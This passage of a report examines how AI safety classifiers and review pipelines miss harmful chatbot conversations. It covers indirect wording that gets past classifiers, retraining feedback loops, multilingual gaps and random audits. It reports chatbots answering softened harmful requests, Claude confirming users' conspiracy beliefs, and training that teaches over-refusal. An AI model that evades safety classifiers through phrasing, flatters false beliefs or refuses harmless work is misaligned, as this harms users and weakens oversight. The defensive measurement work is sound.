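A better explanation is that the chatbot and the classifiers both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the classifier's activations on indirect requests that the chatbot had answered. The flag rate rose from 26% to 100%, although the text had not changed. A difference computed from harmless requests alone raised the rate to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This was one experiment on one classifier, and Karne describes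 the result as consistent with the explanation rather than as proof.

Adding a second classifier barely helps. Alone, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests. Flagging whenever either it or WildGuard did reduced the misses to 108, but also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne limited all 21 possible pairs to flagging 1% of harmless prompts, none that flagged on either score beat the best single classifier. Averaging the two scores did better for one pair, which missed 133. All seven classifiers stacked together missed 184. The fourth step of the procedure therefore shouldn't treat two classifiers' misses of the same harm as independent.

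### Retraining a classifier on its misses

Retraining helped. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, including 105 that the chatbot answered in their indirect form. The results depended on which kinds of wording appeared under each label.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Average recall on 24 unseen benchmarks |
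|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original classifier) | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 44% |

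When only the harmful training requests came in three wordings, the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless requests phrased that way. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of that error, and recall on answered requests still rose from .24 to .89. However, the retrained classifier flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word in an innocent sense, up from 0.4% before retraining. Adding more harmless examples of that kind and penalizing drift from the original classifier's scores on harmless text halved this rate, but the resulting classifier caught fewer requests that use persuasion.

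Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and engineers add them to reduce false alarms. This study took them from OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe requests that chatbots tend to refuse. Most are indirect requests near a harmful topic, and training on them taught the classifier to discount indirect phrasing even in harmful requests. Recall on answered requests fell to 4% when they were added to the harmful requests in their original wording. Adding them to the best training set left recall on answered requests about the same but eliminated the gain on unseen benchmarks.

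A review queue produces hard negatives automatically. The example service flags 4,000 conversations a week by mistake. All of them looked suspicious to some flagger, and they are the only examples labelled harmless in flagged-only data. Their wording may differ from that of the OR-Bench requests, so they may not do the same damage, but a team should check the wording before training on them.

All these requests were single messages in English. They came from benchmarks, so the ratios don't carry over to live traffic, where nobody knows what share of harmful requests is indirect. The text classifiers saw only the request, and a classifier that also read the chatbot's reply would have more evidence in the cases that matter. The pattern recurred with a second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, though for gpt-oss-safeguard it almost disappeared on the indirect versions. A team can repeat the comparison on its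 own chatbot with a set of known harmful requests, a few thousand sampled answers and an LLM judge.

### Languages and dialects

Training data also determines which languages a classifier handles well. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety classifier, reports that a classifier trained only on English missed harmful prompts much more often in translation than in English. An early design added translations of harmful prompts to the training data, but not of harmless ones. The resulting classifier treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm and scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Karne found the same shortcut with indirect wording, where a classifier treats a style that appears under only one label as evidence for that label.

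Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. The test cases were hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and harmless statements that look like hate speech, such as replies that quote it to object to it. Native speakers wrote or checked the cases. The table gives the results for the two most capable systems in five of the languages.

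| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| Spanish | 9% | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| Polish | 19% | 31% | 3% | 64% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

PolyGuard misses less, but it also flags most of the harmless statements. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on tweets. Fully automated moderation in any language would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of the hate speech.

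A more capable model doesn't necessarily close the gap between languages. In nine of the languages, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard ranked hateful statements above harmless ones much better than the smallest version did. In Arabic and romanised Hindi it was hardly better, so the gap grew. PolyGuard ranked statements in those two languages no better than Qwen3Guard 8B, although its training data included both.

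Two cautions apply to these figures. Both systems were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech is outside their intended task, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems. Even so, the direction of the error matters to anyone who counts flags by language. If a service had 1,000 hateful conversations each in English and Arabic, and its classifier missed them at Qwen3Guard 8B's rates, it would flag 914 in English and 366 in Arabic. An analyst might then conclude that English speakers were the larger source of hate speech.

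The best-documented error with dialects is over-flagging. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Gaps between major languages can be modest. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that a deployed labelling system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 72.4 to 79.1 across its five largest language groups. In the lowest-scoring group, the system produced more false alarms than misses.

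Chatbots now seem to handle harmful requests more consistently across languages than these classifiers do. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of unsafe answers on 13 recent models in ten languages. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe answers in languages with few and many online resources were within one percentage point of each other. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. A chatbot may therefore refuse a harmful request in Swahili just as it would in English, even if the classifier misses it. The team would then undercount harmful requests, but the missing flag wouldn't mean that the model had failed.

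A team that tests its own classifier needs enough cases in each language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tested on 100 cases per language, would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages by chance. Testing about 200 cases per language would give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate ten points higher than the rest.

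For some harms, there is no data to test a flagger with. A stranger grooming a child and a sibling planning a surprise may use identical words to ask that chats be kept secret from a parent. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset in any language that contains such pairs of harmful and harmless messages for grooming, coercion or scams.

### What users don't report

On social media, the target of a hateful post may see it and report it. In a private chatbot conversation, only the user can report harmful content, and the user may have asked for it. The people who receive a fraudulent message don't know that a chatbot wrote it.

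Users may also fail to object when they are the ones at risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. The most common severe type, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, the example service would have about 760 such conversations a week.

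Sharma and colleagues checked whether users disliked these conversations by examining a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This pattern held for all three types and was consistent across subject areas. A team that looks for problems among thumbs-down conversations will therefore find fewer of these than it would in a random sample of the same size from all rated conversations.

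The results were more mixed where the transcript showed actual harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's moral judgements or its scripts, and many of those users expressed regret. But approval was still above average when users had adopted a false belief. Complaints can reveal a harm that the user comes to recognise, but a user who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

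Sharma and colleagues caution that people who choose to rate a conversation differ from users in general, that the ratings may over-represent problematic conversations, and that the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed during the year. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. The finding is good evidence that low ratings are a poor way to search for this harm, but much weaker evidence about what users in general prefer.

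The same pattern may appear when users ask for something offensive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) scored user messages for toxicity in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Messages whose answers drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, possibly because people who ask for offensive text are pleased to get it.

Most users give no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of their conversations. Each rating took one click and concerned usefulness. Safety reports usually take more effort, so they are probably rarer. The people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described giving up instead, and some said they would abandon a task if the chatbot hadn't got it working within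 15 to 20 minutes.

In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had recently reported a post. Even these users complained about the effort, worried about their privacy, and often didn't know how platforms judged their reports. Chatbot users have more reason to worry about privacy, because a report shares their own conversation and, under Anthropic's terms, allows it to be used for training even if they have opted out.

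### Reviewers who can see the score

Reviewers correct a classifier by disagreeing with it. Many review tools show them the classifier's score or suggested label beside the conversation, and experiments suggest that people are less likely to disagree with a machine's answer after seeing it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotes from community discussions by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked alone. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but those who saw them reported more confidence and often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers graded the language model against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its measured performance rose significantly. A safety team would have the same circularity problem if it showed reviewers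 a classifier's verdict and then used their labels to compute the classifier's precision.

In the example service, the classifier wrongly flags 4,000 harmless conversations. Suppose reviewers would clear all of them without seeing the classifier's score, but would mistakenly confirm one in ten as harmful if they saw it. Another 400 conversations would then count as harmful, and measured precision would rise from 60% to 64% although the classifier hadn't changed. On an unflagged conversation, seeing a low score could lead a reviewer to miss a harm that the team was looking for.

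Explanations may make this worse. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model got wrong. People also differ in how much they defer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a more negative view of AI corrected its labels more often and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct labels.

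Replacing the reviewer with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models by having them score 20 fixed texts. Some prompts included a low score from an earlier evaluation, which had been chosen at random and so carried no information. Seven models gave lower scores when they saw it. In a second experiment, on industry data labelled by people, a wrong earlier label turned 10% of the judge's correct decisions into the same error and blocked 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. Asking the judge to reason step by step or warning it to ignore the earlier score didn't reduce the overall effect on scores, although the warning did improve accuracy in the industry test.

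The simplest remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has chosen a label. A team that wants to keep suggestions can at least make agreeing with them take some effort. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a review tool that displays a language model's labels but makes reviewers pick a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve". A team can test whether this is enough by hiding the suggestions for a random half of its queue and comparing the labels.

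That comparison is worth running because none of these experiments tested professional safety reviewers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied working moderators and noted that such published research is scarce, but they measured speed, finding that structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%. Trained reviewers with a detailed policy may resist a suggestion better than crowdworkers do, or they may rely on it more after reviewing several hundred conversations in a day.

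### Harms the policy doesn't name

If the policy has no category for a harm, a reviewer can read the whole conversation, feel uneasy and still mark it as harmless. Such a conversation isn't part of M either, so auditors could check the unflagged traffic without making a mistake and still report no problems.

Disempowerment is a recent example. A chatbot that writes every message in someone's relationship breaks no rule against fraud, violence or hate speech, so Sharma and colleagues had to write their own definitions and severity scales before they could count such cases. Similarly, OpenAI was late to add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests. New definitions have flaws too. The disempowerment study's classifier was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also picked up users who made Claude call them "Master".

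Reporting forms can hide unnamed harms at an earlier stage. The social media platforms that Zhang and colleagues studied make users choose a preset label for a complaint. If none fits, the user has to pick the nearest one or give up, and either choice makes the new harm harder to see in the data.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm falls outside existing policies, partly because people count harms by category. A team can collect such evidence by giving reviewers an extra option, "concerning, but no category fits", with a line for the reason. Someone with the authority to change the policy then has to read those reasons regularly. The user's reporting form should include the same option.

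The lists of likely misses also go out of date, because companies sometimes change their models and rules without announcing it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and recorded the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion. A flagger built on another company's model can change just as suddenly. If the team keeps the examples it wrote to test its guesses, it can rerun them on a schedule to see which misses have appeared or gone away.

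## What happens when the pipeline retrains on its own flags

The team's own retraining also changes what the flaggers miss. Each week's reviewed flags feed two loops. In the classifier loop, engineers retrain the classifier on labels from conversations it selected, and the new version selects the next batch. In the chatbot loop, they train the chatbot to refuse or correct what the classifier selected, and this changes what failures remain to be found.

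### The chatbot loop

Suppose the chatbot in the example service fails 4,000 times a week on each of two harms, A and B. A might be openly worded fraud, and B might be fraud that users request in pieces. The flagger catches 90% of the A failures and 10% of the B failures, so reviewers see 3,600 of A and 400 of B. Engineers then train the chatbot on corrected responses to these conversations, which removes 90% of the A failures and none of the B failures.

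| | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failures | 4,000 | 400 | 90% |
| B failures | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0% |
| All failures | 8,000 | 4,400 | 45% |
| Flagged failures | 4,000 | 760 | 81% |

A dashboard that counts flagged failures would show an 81% improvement when the real one is 45%. Retraining cuts failures from harm A by 90% but doesn't reduce those from harm B. A makes up nine-tenths of the flagged failures, so the flagged count falls by 0.9 × 90%, or 81%. But A makes up only half of all failures, so the true count falls by 0.5 × 90%, or 45%. The two figures would match if the flagger caught both harms equally well, or if training reduced both equally. Neither is likely, because most of the flags, and so most of the training examples, come from one harm.

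Recall estimates go out of date whenever the chatbot changes. Here, training the chatbot lowers recall on failures from 50% to 17%, even though the classifier stays the same. A team that measured recall at 50% before training, then doubled its flagged count afterward to estimate the total, would get 1,520 failures instead of the actual 4,400.

The flagged data do contain one clue, provided reviewers record the type of harm. The team can then see that flagged B failures have stayed at 400 a week while flagged A failures have fallen from 3,600 to 360. There is no such clue for a harm that the flagger never catches, because no examples of it reach the flagged data.

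### The classifier loop

To see what classifier retraining does by itself, keep the chatbot fixed, so that A and B go on causing 4,000 failures each. Let r be the classifier's recall on one of the harms. After each round of labelling and retraining, it becomes

r + 0.5 × r × (1 − r).

The classifier improves more on a harm when it has more labelled examples of it, and improves less as less of that harm is left to find. The learning speed of 0.5 is invented, and the rule assumes that labels on A don't help the classifier detect B.

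The team can run its queue in two ways. With a fixed threshold, reviewers read everything that scores above it, however long the queue gets. With a fixed quota, they start at the highest score and stop when their time runs out. In this example, that happens after 4,000 failures, ignoring false alarms. The example also assumes that A conversations score higher than B conversations, since the classifier has trained on far more from A.

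| Retraining rounds | A caught, either way | B caught, fixed threshold | B caught, fixed quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 3,780 | 580 | 220 |
| 2 | 3,884 | 828 | 116 |
| 3 | 3,940 | 1,156 | 60 |
| 4 | 3,970 | 1,567 | 30 |
| 5 | 3,985 | 2,044 | 15 |

The blind spot slowly closes with the fixed threshold, but the queue contains 50% more failures by the fifth round. The quota makes the blind spot grow, because each extra A failure replaces a B failure. The weekly total under the quota stays at 4,000 confirmed failures, so it would not alert the team to the problem.

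If recall on B starts at zero, the rule keeps it there under both systems. The blind spot can also grow under a fixed threshold if engineers treat unflagged conversations as safe. The first training set would then contain 400 B conversations labelled harmful and 3,600 labelled harmless. A classifier that couldn't tell these apart would give each one a 10% chance of being harmful, and with a 50% threshold it would stop flagging them.

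The two loops also affect each other. Once chatbot training has cut A to 400 failures, a team with a quota has 3,600 places left to fill, so it reviews conversations further down the ranking, closer to B. A team with a fixed threshold has a shorter queue and may well move reviewers to other work. So a quota hides B while A is common but can help uncover it afterwards. It helps only if the queue ranks the chatbot's failures. A classifier that scores only the user's messages will keep filling the quota with requests for A that the chatbot now refuses.

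### Patrols that follow their own records

The best-known research on such feedback loops concerns predictive policing, in which software assigns patrols based on past crime records. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records then influence where they are sent next.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large predictive-policing vendor, on the arrest records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. To test for feedback, they increased observed crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent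 police and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions for targeted areas rose increasingly far above those for other areas. This was a simulation, and the comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum notes in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016).

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of balls in two colours, each representing a neighbourhood. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

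When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, the first neighbourhood's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so patrols don't converge to an even split. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second neighbourhood, although it would get 52% of the patrols if they were proportional to crime.

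This happens because the busier neighbourhood's chance of gaining the next ball is always slightly higher than its current share of the balls. With half the balls, its chance is 52%, and with 90% of them, its chance is 90.8%. The advantage is small, but it never reverses. In a version based on two areas of Oakland, the area with more drug use should have settled at 57% of patrols, but its share went to 100%.

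Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the system keeps 10% of the crimes found there and 90% of those found in the other. This has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting. The corrected urn settled on the true ratio in simulations, and PredPol's predictions, though still noisy, fluctuated around it.

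The correction doesn't transfer easily to a safety pipeline. It assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they patrol, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. It also requires police to visit every neighbourhood sometimes. In a pipeline with a fixed threshold, conversations that score below it are never reviewed, so discarding labels for A won't produce any for B. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations as well would provide some.

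Residents' crime reports slow the feedback loop in predictive policing because they don't depend on where the police go. User reports could do the same for a chatbot, but only for harms that users object to. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on Bogotá that simulated predictions from victims' reports. Districts where people reported less got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of their actual crime rate.

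In Semsar and colleagues' own simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, predictive policing developed feedback loops, but so did hot spots policing, the simpler practice of sending officers to areas with many recorded crimes. The predictive system was more accurate and, on average, less biased, though its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland. The direction of a feedback loop therefore depends on the records it starts from, and replacing the software with a simpler rule doesn't remove the loop.

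There is less evidence from real patrols. Semsar and colleagues cite a 2018 randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the hotspots and days when an algorithm did. But the trial didn't examine long-term feedback, and it could have missed a loop that affected both methods.

### Missed clusters

Active learning in text classification has a similar problem. People label the examples a classifier is least certain about, and engineers retrain it on them, which saves a lot of labelling. These examples lie near the decision boundary, whereas a flagger selects those above a threshold, but in both cases the current model's outputs determine which examples it is trained on next.

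If the relevant documents form several distinct groups, the classifier may never select documents from some of those groups for labeling. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call this the missed cluster effect. They report that about a third of the relevant documents in a collection of Reuters news stories were in missed clusters after 100 rounds. In one category, recall reached 54% after 200 rounds, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labels. In another, precision was 100% but recall was 6%, so a team that could measure only precision would not have known that the classifier missed most of the relevant documents.

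*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) shows why the gap lasts. A classifier that has never seen a group of examples is confidently wrong about them, so a pipeline that selects uncertain examples for labelling skips them. In one test on artificial data, a classifier learning to recognise two kinds of names passed over the rarer kind until people had labelled more than 4,000 words. It then selected a few of the rarer names by accident, as uncertain examples of the common kind, and improved rapidly once they were labelled. Had the researchers stopped before that point, performance on the common kind would have looked reasonably good, but the classifier would not have learned the rarer kind at all.

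A rare harm that looks nothing like the known ones is therefore the least likely to be found by such luck. Velipasaoglu and colleagues searched for documents containing terms typical of those already labelled. This raised recall by about 5% in relative terms but didn't help with the smallest categories. *DEUCE* (2025), a more recent paper on active learning, notes that remedies often rely on existing labels, which is a drawback when nobody has labelled the harm.

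Labelling larger units helped more. When Tomanek and colleagues had people label whole sentences instead of single words, they often labelled rarer names along with the common ones. In a collection of biomedical texts, 26% of the sentences that contained the common kind of name also contained the rarer kind, and labelling whole sentences largely removed the effect. It didn't prevent the effect on the artificial data, where the two kinds never appeared in the same sentence.

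A safety team can copy this with little extra work by asking reviewers to label each flagged conversation for every harm in the policy, not only the one that triggered the flag. Reviewers will then find B wherever it occurs alongside A, but not in conversations that contain nothing else suspicious.

### Guardrails that learn from live traffic

The most direct recent study is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It followed a guardrail, a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs and can block them, through six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026. The security company Sangfor made the guardrail, and each round dealt with one new threat that had got past the version then in use. The researchers tested every version on every threat, so their results show how much the guardrail improved on a harm before it was trained on that harm. The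 table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the five threats that came after the first round.

| Threat | Original version | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
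| Harmful requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Training on other threats raised these scores by 3 to 11 points, and the round on the threat itself then added 11 to 74. Even training on closely related threats didn't help much. After the round on territorial misinformation, the score for physical-harm misinformation fell from 71 to 70. The toy rule, in which labels on A do nothing for B, is only slightly too pessimistic for this guardrail.

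Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a system that retrains when a detector marks an input as unusual. The two kinds of misinformation read like ordinary text, so the detector never marked them and the guardrail never learned them. Its scores stayed at 19 and 70. This resembles the toy case in which recall starts at zero, except that here the detector that triggers retraining has zero recall.

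Sangfor overcame the problem partly because people outside the retraining loop noticed the misses. A bank, for example, reported that the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling. The comparison has limits, since Sangfor employees took part in the study and most of the test data came from the company's own traffic. The study shows how little a guardrail learns about harms outside its training data, but it doesn't measure the effect of retraining on raw flags, because each round also trained on synthetic examples that language models wrote from at least 30 illustrations of the threat.

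Other designs have different blind spots. *Lattice* (2026) updates a guardrail when a general safety classifier fires and the guardrail doesn't. In one test it found eight gaps this way, and the updates raised the F1 score from 86% to 93%. But this method can't find a harm that the general classifier also misses, as Ming and colleagues point out. *LiSA* (2026) adapts a guardrail using corrections that users report, so its new cases depend on what users notice and object to.

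At TikTok, models now produce some of the labels that train other models. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* describes a system that accepts a label without human review when the labelling model has very high confidence that a video does or does not break the rules. Tomanek and colleagues' result is a reason to worry about the confident negatives, because a model can be just as confident when it misses a kind of violation that was absent from its training data. TikTok checks a sample of the automatically accepted labels, which could reveal such misses. It also feeds back labels that it corrects after appeals, but creators have little reason to appeal when the system wrongly leaves their video up. Adding a second model as a reviewer helped little because it usually gave the same label as the first.

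Retraining a model on its own labels doesn't always make it more biased. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that bias amplification stays stable if training produces models about as biased as their training data. For a safety classifier, that would mean a blind spot that persists without growing.

### Might the chatbot generalise?

A chatbot may do better than these classifiers. A capable language model trained to refuse openly worded fraud could learn not to help people deceive others, and apply that lesson to requests the flaggers miss. If so, training on A would also reduce B.

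The flagged count would change little if training on A also reduced B failures. Suppose training removes 90% of the A failures, as before, and also half of the B failures. True failures fall by 70% instead of 45%, while flagged failures fall by 86% instead of 81%. Even the separate count for B could mislead, because the few B conversations that get flagged are probably the ones most like A, and training may fix those first.

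The best evidence for generalisation comes from Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful, without any safety training. They then trained copies of it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. For some copies, all the safety examples came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed any harassment examples that also fell under weapons, and any illegal-acts examples that also fell under misinformation.

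These narrowly trained copies were significantly safer than the starting model on HarmBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of harmful request. They also improved on the categories the researchers had removed. The result held for all four sets of written principles used to produce the training responses, though the training carried over better with some sets than with others.

This is evidence that safety training can spread from one topic to another. But the starting model had no safety training, so it had a lot of easy improvements left to make, most of which a production chatbot has already made. HarmBench also consists of requests written to be recognisably harmful, whereas the harms that flaggers miss often look harmless.

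In Karne's experiment, Gemma refused many blunt requests but answered them when they were phrased indirectly, so whatever safety training Google gave it had not fully carried over to softer wording. By contrast, *ROK-FORTRESS* found only small differences between languages in frontier models, which is consistent with good generalisation, although the developers may have trained on those languages. For classifiers, Karne found that retraining on missed requests also improved recall on unseen benchmarks, but the retraining examples had been chosen to cover the blind spot.

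*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests why transfer might be partial. It finds that models have an internal signal for harm in general and separate ones for particular categories, and that both kinds can lead to refusals. Training would help with B if it strengthened the general signal, but might not if it acted mainly on the signal for A. The study covered three models of similar size and didn't test this prediction.

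No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a chatbot on only flagged conversations and another on a mixed sample of traffic, then compared their failures on unflagged conversations. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect safety training to transfer somewhat between harms that users request in similar language, but unsafe to rely on it transferring to harms that look ordinary.

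### Learning to refuse too much

Flagged data can also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. The example service flags 4,000 harmless conversations each week, and pairing them with helpful answers from a writer teaches the chatbot to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. But if engineers keep only the 6,000 conversations confirmed as harmful, every training request that looks like fraud ends in a refusal or a correction, and the chatbot may learn to refuse anything that mentions a bank and a password.

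Reviewers' mistakes add to this. If seeing the classifier's score leads them to confirm 400 harmless conversations, as in the earlier example, about 6% of the confirmed cases will train the chatbot to refuse something it should have answered. Small error rates matter because there is so much ordinary traffic. A chatbot that wrongly refused 1% of harmless conversations would do so nearly 10,000 times a week, while training prevented 3,600 failures in the first toy case.

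The flaggers will rarely catch needless refusals, because they look for harm and these refusals contain none. A chatbot that refused every request would have no flagged failures on the dashboard. Safety benchmarks have the same weakness, so *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also tests models on harmless instructions.

The original version of Sangfor's guardrail caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Ming and colleagues retrained it on both harmful and harmless role-play, and false alarms fell to under 2% with no loss of recall. For new topics such as gambling, they made every harmless example a near miss on the same subject, such as a request for material that discourages gambling. Karne's results with hard negatives are a reason not to add near misses alone. A review queue supplies plenty of near misses for A, but for B it has few harmful examples to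 pair with them.

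## Measuring the misses with a random audit of unflagged conversations

The most direct way to estimate M is with a random audit sample. The team draws unflagged conversations with known probability, labels them, and counts the harmful ones. The flaggers don't affect which conversations the team draws, so a harm they can't recognise is as likely to enter the sample as any other. In the example service, reading 2,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, a fifth of the time reviewers already spend on the flagged queue.

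### Designing the audit

1. Define the population. For the example service, it is every conversation that ended last week and that no flagger had marked by a fixed date.
2. Draw the sample with a random number generator and record each conversation's chance of selection. Here the chance is 2,000 in 990,000, or about 1 in 495.
3. Mix in some flagged conversations and hide all scores and flags, so that reviewers can't tell which are which.
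4. Have reviewers read each conversation in full and label it for every harm in the policy.
5. Scale up the count from the unflagged conversations to estimate M, then calculate recall and prevalence.
6. Work out an interval for each estimate.

The fixed date matters because some flags arrive late. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that posts labeled "rude" on the social network Bluesky received the label after a median of 8.4 days. An auditor who checked after two days would have counted most of those posts as misses.

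Reviewers won't be able to open every conversation in the sample, because users will have deleted some and the retention periods for others will have run out. Drawing replacements could make the estimate of harmful conversations too low, because users may be more likely to delete harmful conversations than harmless ones. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 are missing and 4 of the rest are harmful. The sample then contains anywhere from 4 to 54 harmful conversations. Saving the sample on the day of the draw limits these losses.

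Hiding the flags keeps reviewers from deferring to the classifier. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of sales claims about software for finding legal evidence, calls reviewers "Clever Hanses" if they know or can guess an earlier decision. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. With such reviewers, nobody can bound the error in a recall estimate.

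Mixing in flagged conversations also helps because people are more likely to overlook something when it is rare. In the breast-screening study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians found certain cancers when half the cases contained cancer, but missed the same cancers when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and describes the effect as stubborn.

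If the team adds 500 flagged conversations to the 2,000, about 300 of the 500 will be harmful, so roughly one in eight conversations that reviewers read will be harmful. The team can also use these 300 to measure how many harmful conversations its reviewers miss. If reviewers label only 270 of them as harmful, they catch 90%, and the team can divide its estimate of M by 0.9. The corrected estimate will probably still be too low, because harms that a flagger has already caught tend to be easier to see.

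A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful would add about two false positives to a sample of 2,000. A second reviewer should therefore read every conversation labeled harmful, without being told the first verdict, and a third should settle disagreements.

### From four finds to an interval

Suppose the reviewers find 4 harmful conversations among the 2,000, a rate of 0.2%. The estimate of M is 990,000 × 4 / 2,000 = 1,980. Recall is then 6,000 / 7,980, or 75%, and prevalence is 0.8%.

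A different random 2,000 might have contained two harmful conversations, or seven. A 95% interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with finding four. At the upper limit, about 0.51%, a sample would contain four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At the lower limit, about 0.055%, a sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. Applied to 990,000 conversations, these limits give between 540 and 5,060 misses, and so a recall between 54% and 92%. This range is wide, but narrower than the 0.6% to 100% that the flagged data alone allowed.

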